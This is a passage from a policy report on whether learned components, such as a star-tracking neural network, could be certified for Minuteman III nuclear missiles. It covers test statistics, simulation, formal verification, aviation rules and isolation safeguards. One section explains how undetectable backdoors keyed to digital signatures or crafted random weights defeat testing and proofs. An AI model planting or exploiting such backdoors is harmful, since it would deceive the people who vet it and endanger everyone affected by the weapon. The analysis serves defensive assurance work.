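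A network with untraceable parameters would fit the permanent category best, because no repair is likely to make them readable. Its developers would probably prefer to classify the deviation as technical. They would then have to show that the network was essentially as safe as software that met the rule, which is difficult without traceable parameters.

The rules may be more flexible for older missiles. When current development standards aren't feasible, developers may modify existing certified software under the standard they originally used. The Department of the Air Force gives a 1988 standard as an example. This exception seems meant to keep old code in service, and it would be hard to justify for a new neural network in Minuteman III.

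For a neural network, deviations may lead to better evidence than ordinary approval. The Department of the Air Force treats full compliance with its design criteria as rigorous enough without further risk management. If an office complies by other means, it must produce a probabilistic risk assessment of the system. The combined risk must be no worse than "high", which ranks below "very high", "extreme" and "existential".

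An office that persuaded the Safety Center to treat the parameters as mere data could therefore avoid this assessment, although the numerical limits on critical functions would still apply. An office that admitted it could not trace the parameters would have to estimate how often the network fails and what happens when it does. It might be tempted to choose a convenient failure rate, so the Safety Center should refuse the deviation unless the office can support that rate with tests.

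## How much can testing and mathematical proof show?

Tests can support a failure rate only as low as their number allows. Suppose a component fails each test with probability p, and that the tests are independent of each other and resemble real use. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5 percent chance, and rule out anything higher with 95 percent confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

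p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The component may be much better than this, but the tests alone can't show it.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Time needed at three flights a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7 percent | 27 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 1,000 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 million years |
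| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 billion years |

### How many flight tests are there?

The Air Force test-launches about three Minuteman III missiles a year. It launched an unarmed one on 17 November 2026, according to Minot Daily News' *ICBM test launch verifies system reliability* (2026), and London Loves Business' *US tests nuclear missile launch system* (2026) reports that this was the third such test of the year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Global Strike Command Launches Minuteman ICBM Test* (2026) puts the usual number at two or three, while The Electric (2026) puts it at three or four. The number may fall, because the Defense Secretary gave the Air Force a waiver in 2020 to fly fewer tests and save parts (Breaking Defense, 2025).

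Minuteman III test flights could continue through 2045, according to Military Times' *US Air Force may keep Minuteman III nukes operating until 2050* (2025). At three flights a year, a learned component that first flew in 2027 would make 57 flights by the end of 2045. Even if it never failed, its true failure rate could be as high as 5.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The missile itself has a longer record. The U.S. Air Force's *GT 255 ICBM test launch verifies multiple reentry vehicles, system reliability* (2026) reports more than 300 similar tests over several decades. If all 300 had succeeded, the limit would be about 1 percent. But in November 2023 the Air Force had to destroy a missile in flight when something went wrong, according to the Associated Press' *Air Force terminates missile test flight due to anomaly* (2023). A single failure raises the limit from about 3/n to about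 4.7/n. Those flights also tested other components, so the hypothetical star model and every retrained version of it would each start with no record.

A hundred star camera pictures from one flight provide far less evidence than a hundred independent tests, because they share the same camera, the same lighting and much of the same sky. Even separate flights can be too similar. The March and November launches in 2026 both took place at 11:01 p.m. in California, so designers would learn little from them about glare after a daytime launch.

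### Which parts do the detonation limits cover?

The limits on accidental detonation, one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime and one in a million per accident, apply to the warhead and are far lower than anyone could demonstrate with flight tests. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) states them as limits on premature detonation caused by "warhead component malfunctions" when the warhead is receiving no input signals other than specified ones, such as those for monitoring. Neither a star model in the missile's guidance system nor a camera program at the fence is a warhead component. The four surety standards cover the whole weapon system, but the Department of Defense's *The DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Elements* (1996) makes clear that they are qualitative.

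The same 1996 manual sets a looser limit for the period between launch and the final arming signal, when the chance of a premature detonation from a warhead malfunction must not exceed one in 10,000. The Air Force requires the chance of false navigation validation to be below one in 1,000 per missile, which is the published limit most relevant to the star model. Showing that directly would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Flight tests would take a thousand years to provide that many trials, but a simulator could run them in minutes.

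The weapons laboratories don't establish the warhead figures by counting tests either. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that too few weapons had been in accidents to support any useful statistics. In the late 1960s, engineers at Sandia, one of the laboratories, began exposing components to fires and other abnormal conditions. They were shocked to find that switches and circuit boards meant to block electrical energy behaved unpredictably. The laboratories then turned to passive safety features that fail in a safe state and behave in ways engineers can predict from physics. The engineers support these predictions with computer models and a limited number of physical tests.

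Weapon designers combine several safety features. If each of two subsystems fails in one accident in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail in one accident in a million. Multiplying the failure rates like this is wrong if one event can defeat both subsystems. When a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs.

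This argument would not apply to a neural network in the warhead. Its designers would know of no physical reason why it had to fail safely, so they would have to rely on tests of the network or on other parts that made its failures harmless.

### The limits of testing software

Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

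Engineers had hoped to save time by tracking how a program improves as they fix it and extrapolating the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.077 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would reach the goal after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

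Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after watching a program run without failure for t₀ hours. For someone who starts with no opinion about the program, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If the only evidence about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, there is only an even chance that it will last as long again. Strong evidence from elsewhere can justify more confidence, but then most of the confidence comes from that evidence and not from the test. For example, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours, and wants to expect a million hours without failure, essentially has to expect the million hours before the test begins.

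The developer's track record is one possible source of such evidence. If a development method has succeeded on all n projects so far, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2), under the same assumption of initial ignorance. That is 92 percent after ten successes. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. A company that has built ten reliable conventional guidance programs has not shown that it can build a reliable neural network, and no ballistic missile is publicly known to contain a learned component that could serve as a precedent. Combining a good record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the improvement falls well short of what is needed to meet the strictest requirements.

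Neither paper argues that testing is useless. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that many readers wrongly credited them with proposing a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect. For the star model, a failure rate of one in 1,000 might be low enough if later checks catch most of its mistakes.

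### When do simulated trials count?

The strongest reply to the 1993 papers is that computers can now run an enormous number of simulated tests. Butler and Finelli allowed for this for programs that rarely receive inputs and are quick to test. They calculated that about 1.3 years of testing could show that a program meets the one-in-a-billion requirement if it receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each. They set such programs aside because aircraft controls process at least ten inputs a second.

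The star model is closer to the exception, because it runs for only a few minutes per flight. If generating and checking one simulated image took a tenth of a second, 3 million images would take three and a half days on one computer. A thousand computers could process 3 billion in the same time.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions and whether the testers have the right answers to compare with. The second doubt is much smaller for star images than for a model that judges whether an attack is under way, because the simulator places the stars and testers can get the right answers from its records.

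A little algebra shows why the first doubt matters so much. Suppose the simulator reproduces conditions correctly for all but a fraction d of real flights, and the model fails on a fraction s of the flights it does reproduce. The worst case is that the model fails on every flight the simulator gets wrong, so

real failure rate ≤ s + d.

Testers can make s as small as they like by running more simulations, but this does not reduce d. They can estimate d only by comparing the simulator with real flights. If 80 flights reveal nothing that the simulator lacks, d could still be as high as 3.7 percent. Three billion simulated images would then support a weaker claim than 3,000 real flights.

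Ground tests can reduce d, the difference between the simulator and the world, more cheaply than flights. Engineers can photograph artificial stars with the actual camera, shake it, heat it and shine bright lights into it. They can also fly the camera on other rockets. These tests leave out some combinations of conditions, but each test removes a possible difference. Chenni and colleagues found a large difference when they moved from computer-generated images of a satellite to laboratory photographs.

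A simulated trial can reasonably count as a test of the star model if:

- the testers choose lighting, camera faults and viewing directions about as often as they would occur in service, or correct for the difference;
- they generate each trial separately, instead of making small variations on a few scenes;
- real measurements support the way the simulator treats the conditions that matter most, such as glare;
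- the testers did not take the simulator from the developer.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If the developer's simulator leaves out satellite streaks, for example, the model has never learned to handle them, and testers who use the same simulator will not discover this.

Simulation provides stronger evidence when the model fails a test than when it passes. If the model misreads one image that could really occur, it has a fault, even if the simulator is inaccurate in many other ways.

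### Is it safer to use two programs?

Another reply is to have several teams write different programs for the same task and let the programs vote. Butler and Finelli show the appeal of this with a calculation. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testing the individual programs would then be enough, without testing the whole system to that level.

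Separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 percent of the inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are simply harder than others, even for teams that never talk to each other. Suppose two star programs each fail on one image in 1,000. If every image were equally hard, they would both fail on one in a million. Now suppose instead that all the failures come from the 1 percent of images with glare, and that each program fails on a tenth of those. Each still fails on one image in 1,000, but the chance that both fail is

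0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as high.

Pairing a neural network with a conventional star program is probably better than pairing two networks, because the two work differently. But both would use the same photograph, so a bad one could make both fail. In the night-sky test by Sohn and colleagues, the conventional program Tetra failed on 14 of 67 photographs and the neural network SIGNN++ failed on one. If their failures were independent, the chance of both failing on the same photograph would be about 0.3 percent. If Tetra also failed on the one photograph that SIGNN++ missed, the measured joint rate would be 1.5 percent. Sixty-seven photographs are too few to establish how often the two fail together, and designers who wanted to claim a very low joint rate would have to measure it directly, which would again require a huge number of tests.

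### What can a proof about a neural network cover?

Testing checks one input at a time, while formal verification mathematically proves a statement about every input in a set. For the star model, a typical statement would be that the model names the same stars in a particular photograph and in every image whose pixels each differ from the photograph's by no more than a small number ε.

Such a set can be huge. If each pixel in a 100-by-100 image may stay the same or become one step brighter or darker, there are 3^10,000 possible images. No computer could test them all, but one proof can cover the whole set.

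The simplest tools work by following ranges of numbers through the network. Take a unit that computes

y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3),

where x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible output is 0.2 and the largest is 0.8. The tool passes this range to the next layer and continues until it has a range for each of the network's final scores. If the score for the correct star is always above the scores for the others, the proof is complete.

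The ranges often become too wide to prove anything, because the tool treats the units in a layer as independent even though they depend on the same pixels. Better tools track some of these relationships and also divide the problem into cases. If the constant in the example were −0.7 instead of −0.3, the expression could be negative or positive, so the tool might have to check one case in which the unit outputs zero and another in which it does not. With 30 such units there could be a billion cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly for every network.

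In practice the tools do much better than the worst case. Their developers compare them each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. The problems have included image classifiers with millions of parameters, so a star model with a million parameters is not obviously too large. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because a tool may handle a large network when each pixel can change only slightly and run out of time on a smaller one when the changes are bigger.

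The more serious limitation is that proving the model gives the same answer for all nearby images doesn't show that the answer is right. If the model misreads the original photograph, it can pass by misreading all the nearby images in the same way. The proof also covers only images close to the photographs someone chose, and a real image with a satellite streak across it may be far from all of them.

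Testers could ask for proof of a more useful statement, that for every direction in a patch of sky and every amount of blur up to some limit, the model either names the stars correctly or gives no answer. To prove this, they would have to add a mathematical description of the camera to the network, and the proof would then be about that description. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about conventional software in 1993, writing that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its environment "rather than to the product itself in the real world". If the description leaves out glare, the proof doesn't cover images with glare. In the inequality above, a proof can reduce s to zero, but it can't reduce d.

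The proof must also describe the arithmetic that the processor performs. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but a flight computer rounds its results. The difference is usually tiny, but it can matter when two stars have nearly equal scores.

### Machine-checked proof for the surrounding code

Proof is more useful for the conventional code around the model. This code includes the program that does the network's arithmetic, the checks on its messages and the software that combines its correction with the inertial estimate. These programs are short, and engineers can write down what they should do. For example, they could prove that the combining software never applies a correction larger than a set limit, whatever the star model sends it. Such a limit can make a wrong answer less harmful.

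In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance about small, well-understood programs, but that no such programs yet existed. Researchers have since proved substantial programs correct. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that they had verified the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took about 20 person-years, which is why few projects followed.

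AI changes how much work a proof requires from people, because AI systems can now write long proofs in a form that a proof checker, a comparatively small program, can verify step by step. The AI need not be reliable, because the checker rejects any faulty step. The verification organisation could run its own copy of the checker, so it would not have to trust the developer or the AI. This fits the Air Force's practice of giving testers their own tools. For secret code, the AI would have to run on classified computers, as the one used for Aires Tide did.

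Stating the right theorem remains difficult. The AI can prove that a correction never exceeds 500 metres, but engineers must decide whether 500 metres is the right limit. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the engineers meant, because the checker will accept a proof of the wrong statement. An AI that helps write both the specification and the proof could introduce this kind of mistake, so people independent of the developer should review every line of the specification, which will usually be much shorter than the proof.

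The star model itself is still just as hard to specify. Nobody can write a short formula for "this image shows the star Vega" that covers every real photograph, which is one reason to use machine learning.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Vetting a component through tests and proofs is harder if the developer is malicious. A tester who happened to try white patches could have found the backdoor in the digit experiment by Clarke and colleagues. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test.

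"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives two main results. In the first, the tester can submit inputs to the model and see its answers but can't look inside. The backdoor reacts only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, a code that shows a message is authentic. Without the secret key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original is as hard as forging a signature, so testing a billion inputs would be as useless as testing a thousand. The result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which nearly all cryptographers believe.

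The second result is more alarming but narrower. It holds even when the tester can read all the parameters and the training data. It applies to certain simple models in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the rest. The attacker trains the model normally but chooses the "random" numbers in a special way. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers generally assume, nobody can efficiently tell these numbers from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove the same for every neural network trained in the usual way.

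Formal verification would not solve this problem either. A sound tool certifies only true claims, so it would never certify a set of images that contained a working trigger. It would probably run out of time without finding the trigger. But verification tools often run out of time on networks without triggers too, so the testers would learn little from this result.

These results matter for the Air Force's strictest software check, which includes a search for sabotage. For a learned component, testing the finished model can't complete that search, so the testers would also need evidence about how the model was made. Repeating the training themselves, with their own random numbers and a training program they trusted, would remove a backdoor that the developer had planted in the random numbers or added after training, but not one that came from poisoned training data. They would therefore also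 have to control the source of the data.

An attacker would also have to get the trigger in front of the camera. This is much harder for the star model than for an intruder detector, although a saboteur inside the programme might tamper with the star camera.

### AI agents in military command

The calculation at the start of this section assumes that every test examines the same thing. A frozen star model meets this condition, but an AI agent that supports a command staff may not. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such testing could show.

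Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then identified eight assumptions about a system that these practices depend on. For example, testers assume that they can describe the possible inputs in advance, that the system will behave similarly when they repeat a test, and that evidence about separate parts will still hold once the parts are connected. They argue that agents weaken all eight assumptions.

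Memory is a good example. In one of their scenarios, an agent tracks ships and aircraft for a naval force, decides which sensors to query, and carries its memory from one watch to the next. After a month, its memory differs from the one the testers examined, even though nobody has updated the software, so the testers can't simply apply their count of failure-free tests to the agent in its current state.

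Long chains of actions are also hard to test. If an agent took 20 steps to prepare a plan and got each one right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the whole chain correctly only 82 percent of the time. This figure may be wrong, because each step uses the result of the one before. An early mistake about an enemy unit's position could affect every later step, so testers have to examine whole sequences rather than just multiply the success rates of single steps.

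Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims about agents, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission, that software blocks particular actions, or that an agent's results vary by a measured amount from run to run. Some evidence would have to come from monitoring the agent in service. They also suggest setting conditions under which test results expire and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Staff who use an agent for planning could withdraw it when its evidence expired, but a missile crew could not withdraw a component already in flight.

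The study relies on public documents and about a dozen interviews, so classified programmes may already have better methods. The researchers inferred most of the problems from the properties of agents, without running any tests. They also excluded older kinds of machine learning, so their findings apply to AI that informs commanders but barely apply to a small frozen model inside a missile. For such a model, most of the eight assumptions still hold after certification, as long as nobody changes its parameters or the equipment that supplies its inputs.

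## What do aviation, nuclear power and conventional weapons rules require of machine learning?

Civil aviation has the most detailed proposals for certifying learned components, though most are still drafts. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a March 2024 concept paper, which guides companies but does not bind them. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first regulations on trustworthy AI, partly to carry the European Union's AI Act into aviation law. The public comment period closed in March 2026, but by September the agency had not responded to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

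Aircraft makers also rely on standards that engineers from industry and government write together. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are drafting one for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. An early ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee missed that date, and in the autumn EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

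The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to start with individual products and write general rules later, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by the industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety gives principles but no detailed requirements.

Nuclear power regulators have also focused on principles. In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators published a joint paper on AI that advises developers but creates no new law. Military rules are more binding but less specific about machine learning. The main ones are the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, last rewritten in January 2023, and JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI.

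### How much may depend on a learned component?

Aviation engineers give each part of an aircraft an assurance level according to the worst effect its failure could have. Level A, the highest, is for parts whose failure could be catastrophic, such as software that could make the aircraft crash. Developers must produce more evidence for higher levels.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | EASA, 2024 concept paper | SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025 draft |
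|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Not accepted at first | Not covered |
| B | Hazardous | Not accepted at first | Not covered |
| C | Major | Accepted if people labelled the training examples | Covered |
| D | Minor | Accepted | Covered |

A star model whose mistake could lead to a nuclear explosion in the wrong place would surely belong at level A, which neither document allows. Aircraft designers do argue for a lower level when an independent backup would catch a mistake. The star model's developers might make the same argument about the missile's navigation validation, but that validation would have to be independent of the model, and EASA does not accept a lower level for items inside the learned component.

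The first American test case was much less demanding. Collins Aerospace wanted to replace a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes with a small neural network. It chose this function because it was at level D and a pilot could ignore the advice. Collins gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the two sides then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly a company's account of its own success. The case shows that a neural network can fit into an existing certification process, but a wrong altitude recommendation would do far less harm than a wrong aim point.

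The nuclear power regulators rank uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and by how much the AI does without a person. The document search tool that the Diablo Canyon power station in California began installing in 2024 is at the low end, and is much like the records agent the Air Force wants for Minuteman III. A model that controlled a reactor's cooling by itself would be at the high end on both scales. Using two scales helps because a person's involvement and the harm from a failure can vary separately. For example, a classifier in missile test equipment may have a technician beside it, but a fault it misses can still end up in the weapon.

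EASA (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may need no formal approval if someone independently checks everything it produces, but it should need approval if people rely on its output in safety work without that check. By this standard, the AI that proposed designs for Aires Tide needs little vetting of its own, while the classifier in the test equipment needs a lot.

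Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials must usually approve a weapon before development and again before fielding if it can select and engage targets without further human action. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are generally exempt from this review. A ballistic missile that uses a star model to navigate would probably be exempt, since the model helps it reach a target that people chose. The missile would still need the directive's ordinary testing, but the component most likely to send it off course would not get the extra review. JSP 936 covers office software as well as weapons, and requires defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for their use of AI.

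A newer question is whether a component that performs better should face less scrutiny. EASA's draft third concept paper would let a system that makes flying safer overall drop one assurance level, unless its failure could be catastrophic, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary. That exception would rule out the same argument for a missile component, such as a network that reads more star images than a conventional program.

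### Defining the operating domain

Conventional aviation software must meet the same traceability rule that neural networks in nuclear weapons struggle to meet. For learned components, EASA replaces part of this rule with a written description of the conditions the component must handle, called its operational design domain. A broader description covers the whole system.

For the star model, the domain might include every direction the camera could face, the range of exposure times, the fastest rotation of the missile and the brightest glare. It would also need to describe the camera. Instead of looking for the line of code that handles glare, a reviewer would check that:

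- the domain states how much glare the model must tolerate;
- the training and test images contain enough glare of that kind;
- the model performs well enough on those test images;
- the system recognises glare beyond the limit and does something safe.

Describing the operating domain is an improvement on tracing requirements to functions that only multiply and add. But someone has to think of a condition such as glare to include it, and a condition missing from the domain will probably be missing from the training images and the tests too. Developers also have little help in writing the description. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method because EASA had defined the concepts without explaining how to apply them.

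Weapons rules define the domain more loosely. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that commanders intend. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator for more input. A missile in flight can't ask an operator, so its only option would be to stop the engagement. Nuclear power station licences have long set operating limits, such as permitted temperatures and pressures, but these describe the plant, not a particular model's inputs. A reactor could be well within its limits while a model receives data from a new sensor unlike anything the model was trained on.

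### Data and explanation

Learning assurance, EASA's new form of evidence, means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the model performs well on new data. Developers must define good data for their component, including how complete it must be and how accurate its labels must be, and then check their data against that definition. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers also have to record which data and training runs produced each version of the model. An investigator who found a fault in the star model could then trace it to the images that caused it.

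EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the model could be in service than in testing. One simple limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a frozen model has a measured error rate on n independent test images, then with probability 1 − δ

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

A model that misreads 1 percent of 30,000 test images would have a true error of at most about 1.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This bound holds only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images in service, and if the developers did not use the test images to choose or tune the model. The domain description is supposed to make the first condition plausible. EASA acknowledges that some methods needed for its hardest objectives do not exist yet, which is one reason it excludes levels A and B.

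EASA wants engineers, certifiers and accident investigators to have detailed information about how a model produces its results, and pilots to have explanations short enough to use in flight. Only the detailed information matters for the star model, because nobody watches it work. Short explanations matter a great deal for a program that warns a commander of a possible attack, because the commander may have only seconds to read them.

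Directive 3000.09 similarly calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. It does not specify how much explanation is enough for a network with a million parameters. The directive does bind the Pentagon, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues overstate the case for the United States when they write that no binding standards govern how militaries design, validate or deploy AI. Their complaint about missing metrics is fairer, since a developer could satisfy much of the directive's wording without stating an acceptable error rate.

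### Should regulators examine the process or the product?

The FAA has doubts about the draft joint standard because the standard focuses on how developers build a model rather than on what the finished model does. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency has listed six properties in meetings with industry that it wants developers to measure. They are the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its results, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data covers the valid inputs.

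The FAA's concern is reasonable because a company can follow every step of a good process, keep excellent records and still produce a model that fails in bright light. The committee replies that its process includes performance requirements and tests. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Developers must state how many errors of each kind the system can tolerate, and a model that makes more does not qualify. A similar statement would close a gap in the Air Force's navigation rule, which leaves room to argue that naming the wrong star is not a failure.

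Measurements of the finished model would be less conclusive for a missile than for an aircraft, because missiles have few test flights and the model might contain hidden triggers. Records of the training process would help, but independent testers would have to check them because the developer writes them.

Independent testing also requires staff, and the Pentagon has recently cut them. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983 to check how weapons perform in realistic conditions, issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own operational tests, but the cuts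 left fewer people outside the services to question the results as AI was making them harder to interpret.

### Learning, monitoring and changes

Aviation regulators start with frozen models, which stop learning before approval. The EASA paper of 2024 and the joint standard cover only frozen models. The FAA's first approvals will also be for these models, which it calls "learned" as opposed to "learning" AI. In June, EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Developers can still freeze a model trained this way before it enters service.

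The hardware and data around a frozen model can still change. Under EASA's approach, a change to the computer that runs the model triggers an analysis of which evidence is still valid, and the old approval does not carry over automatically. Developers must also show that the model performs no worse after it is converted from the training computer to the aircraft's smaller one. EASA suggests that authorities ask how the operator will detect changes in the data, falling performance and unexpected behaviour once the system is in service. It also wants systems to record enough data for accident investigators.

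American rules have long let the owner of a nuclear power plant make some changes without asking the regulator first. The owner needs permission if, for example, the change more than minimally raises the chance that important equipment will malfunction, or could cause a malfunction with a result not considered in the safety analysis. This test is sensible for a new pump but much harder to apply to a retrained model, which may fail on different inputs from the old one. The details of the rules may change, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to finish rewriting its regulations within 18 months.

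Directive 3000.09 requires testers to check that changes made after operational testing have not damaged a weapon's critical safety features. Testers look for new operating states and changed transitions between states, then test those. This works for conventional software, where an engineer can list states such as "searching" and "tracking". But retraining a model that identifies stars might change which stars it confuses without changing any of these states. Testers would have to run the retrained model on a large set of images and compare its answers with the old ones one by one.

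### What does not transfer to a missile?

Airlines can learn from service because their aircraft fly so much. If 1,000 airliners carry a component and each flies 3,000 hours a year, the component accumulates 3 million hours of use annually. A star model that ran for five minutes on each of three test flights a year would accumulate 15 minutes annually, and would need 12 million years to match one year of airliner use. EASA's draft guidance reportedly also lets developers run a new system in "shadow operations", where it processes real data but has no effect on the aircraft. The Air Force could do this with a star camera, but only on its few test flights.

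The shortage of operating hours is a problem for components that work in flight, but not for everything in a missile system. An intruder detector running continuously at each of 400 silos would gather 3.5 million hours a year, more than the airliners in the example. Its owners could measure false alarms very accurately, but they would learn much less about missed intruders because real attacks on silos are rare.

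Aviation's rules also rely on people who can step in. EASA classifies systems by how much authority the human keeps, and its 2024 guidance covers only systems that a person can override at any time. A model that acts in a missile after launch would probably belong in the highest category, where the system makes decisions and acts on them without supervision. EASA began to cover that category only in its 2026 draft.

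If a nuclear power station's instruments disagree, the operators or the protection system can usually put it in a safer state by shutting the reactor down. The fuel still needs cooling and the owner loses money, but a needless shutdown is normally a nuisance. Nuclear weapons have no fallback with such minor consequences, because every needless block is a failure of "always". A rule borrowed from reactors would therefore favour "never", and somebody in the military would have to openly accept more failures of "always".

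The biggest difference between civil systems and nuclear missile systems is that missile systems face an enemy. A failure rate describes how often a component fails on inputs that arrive more or less by chance. If a model misreads one image in a million, an airline can expect to see that image very rarely, but an enemy who finds it can present it every time. The draft aviation standard leaves out information security, and EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on it. EASA does require a security assessment, but civil regulators worry much more about people breaking into a system than about people studying its sensors for years to deceive them.

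Conventional weapons rules are a better guide here. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and uses practical countermeasures. Armies can also learn from combat, as Russia and Ukraine do with drones, and replace a model the other side has learned to fool. A nuclear missile force would get no such feedback before the one time its missiles were needed, so its testers would need a team that plays the enemy, with enough time and access to search for weaknesses in the warning and security models.

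Rules borrowed from another field can mislead, and a framework from Richard and colleagues helps show why. A case for fielding a system needs claims about what it will do, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims. A missile programme could copy aviation's claims and produce the same kinds of test reports. But aviation's argument rests partly on pilots being able to intervene and regulators learning from early service, and copying the paperwork would not give the missile programme those protections.

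Civil regulators still refuse learned components at the two highest levels, even though they have far more data than nuclear forces and face less hostile conditions. That is a reason for nuclear forces to be at least as strict. However, those limits may reflect inexperience more than any proven danger, and EASA plans to revisit them. A missile's star model also has a narrower task than many aircraft systems, and its owner can afford tests that no airline would pay for. These points justify letting the Air Force study such a model and fly it on test missiles, but they do little to justify fielding one before civil regulators have approved anything comparable, because the Air Force can still navigate its missiles with conventional software while it waits.

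## Which design safeguards limit the harm a failed component can do?

If the Air Force put a learned component in a missile, testing could not rule out a wrong answer, so the rest of the system would have to limit the harm it could do. Weapon designers already take this approach with conventional parts. The Department of Defense distinguishes safety, which concerns how things fail, from reliability, which concerns what must work. Safety therefore rests mostly on passive features, such as a barrier that still blocks electricity after every computer has crashed.

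Safety should not depend on the complicated part working. Designers should assume that a learned component can produce any output its format allows, at the worst possible moment, and then work out the consequences.

### Barriers, signals and codes

Isolation is the simplest safeguard. In a modern American warhead, a physical barrier surrounds the components essential to a detonation and keeps out stray electrical energy, including lightning. The Department of the Air Force applies the same idea to software by requiring developers to separate surety-critical functions from all others. The small pieces of code that start or pass on a critical signal may do nothing else. Programs can run on separate single-core processors, or under an operating system that strictly divides the memory between them. A multi-core processor usually isn't enough by itself, because its cores share memory.

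If the hypothetical star model ran on its own processor and could send only a position correction, a fault could make that correction wrong but couldn't affect a launch command. The Department of the Air Force also allows only the authorisation and launch controls to start a launch sequence. Until a launch order arrives, the weapon system must not contain enough information to generate a launch. If the designers have met that rule, software that took over every computer at a missile base would still lack information it needed to launch a missile.

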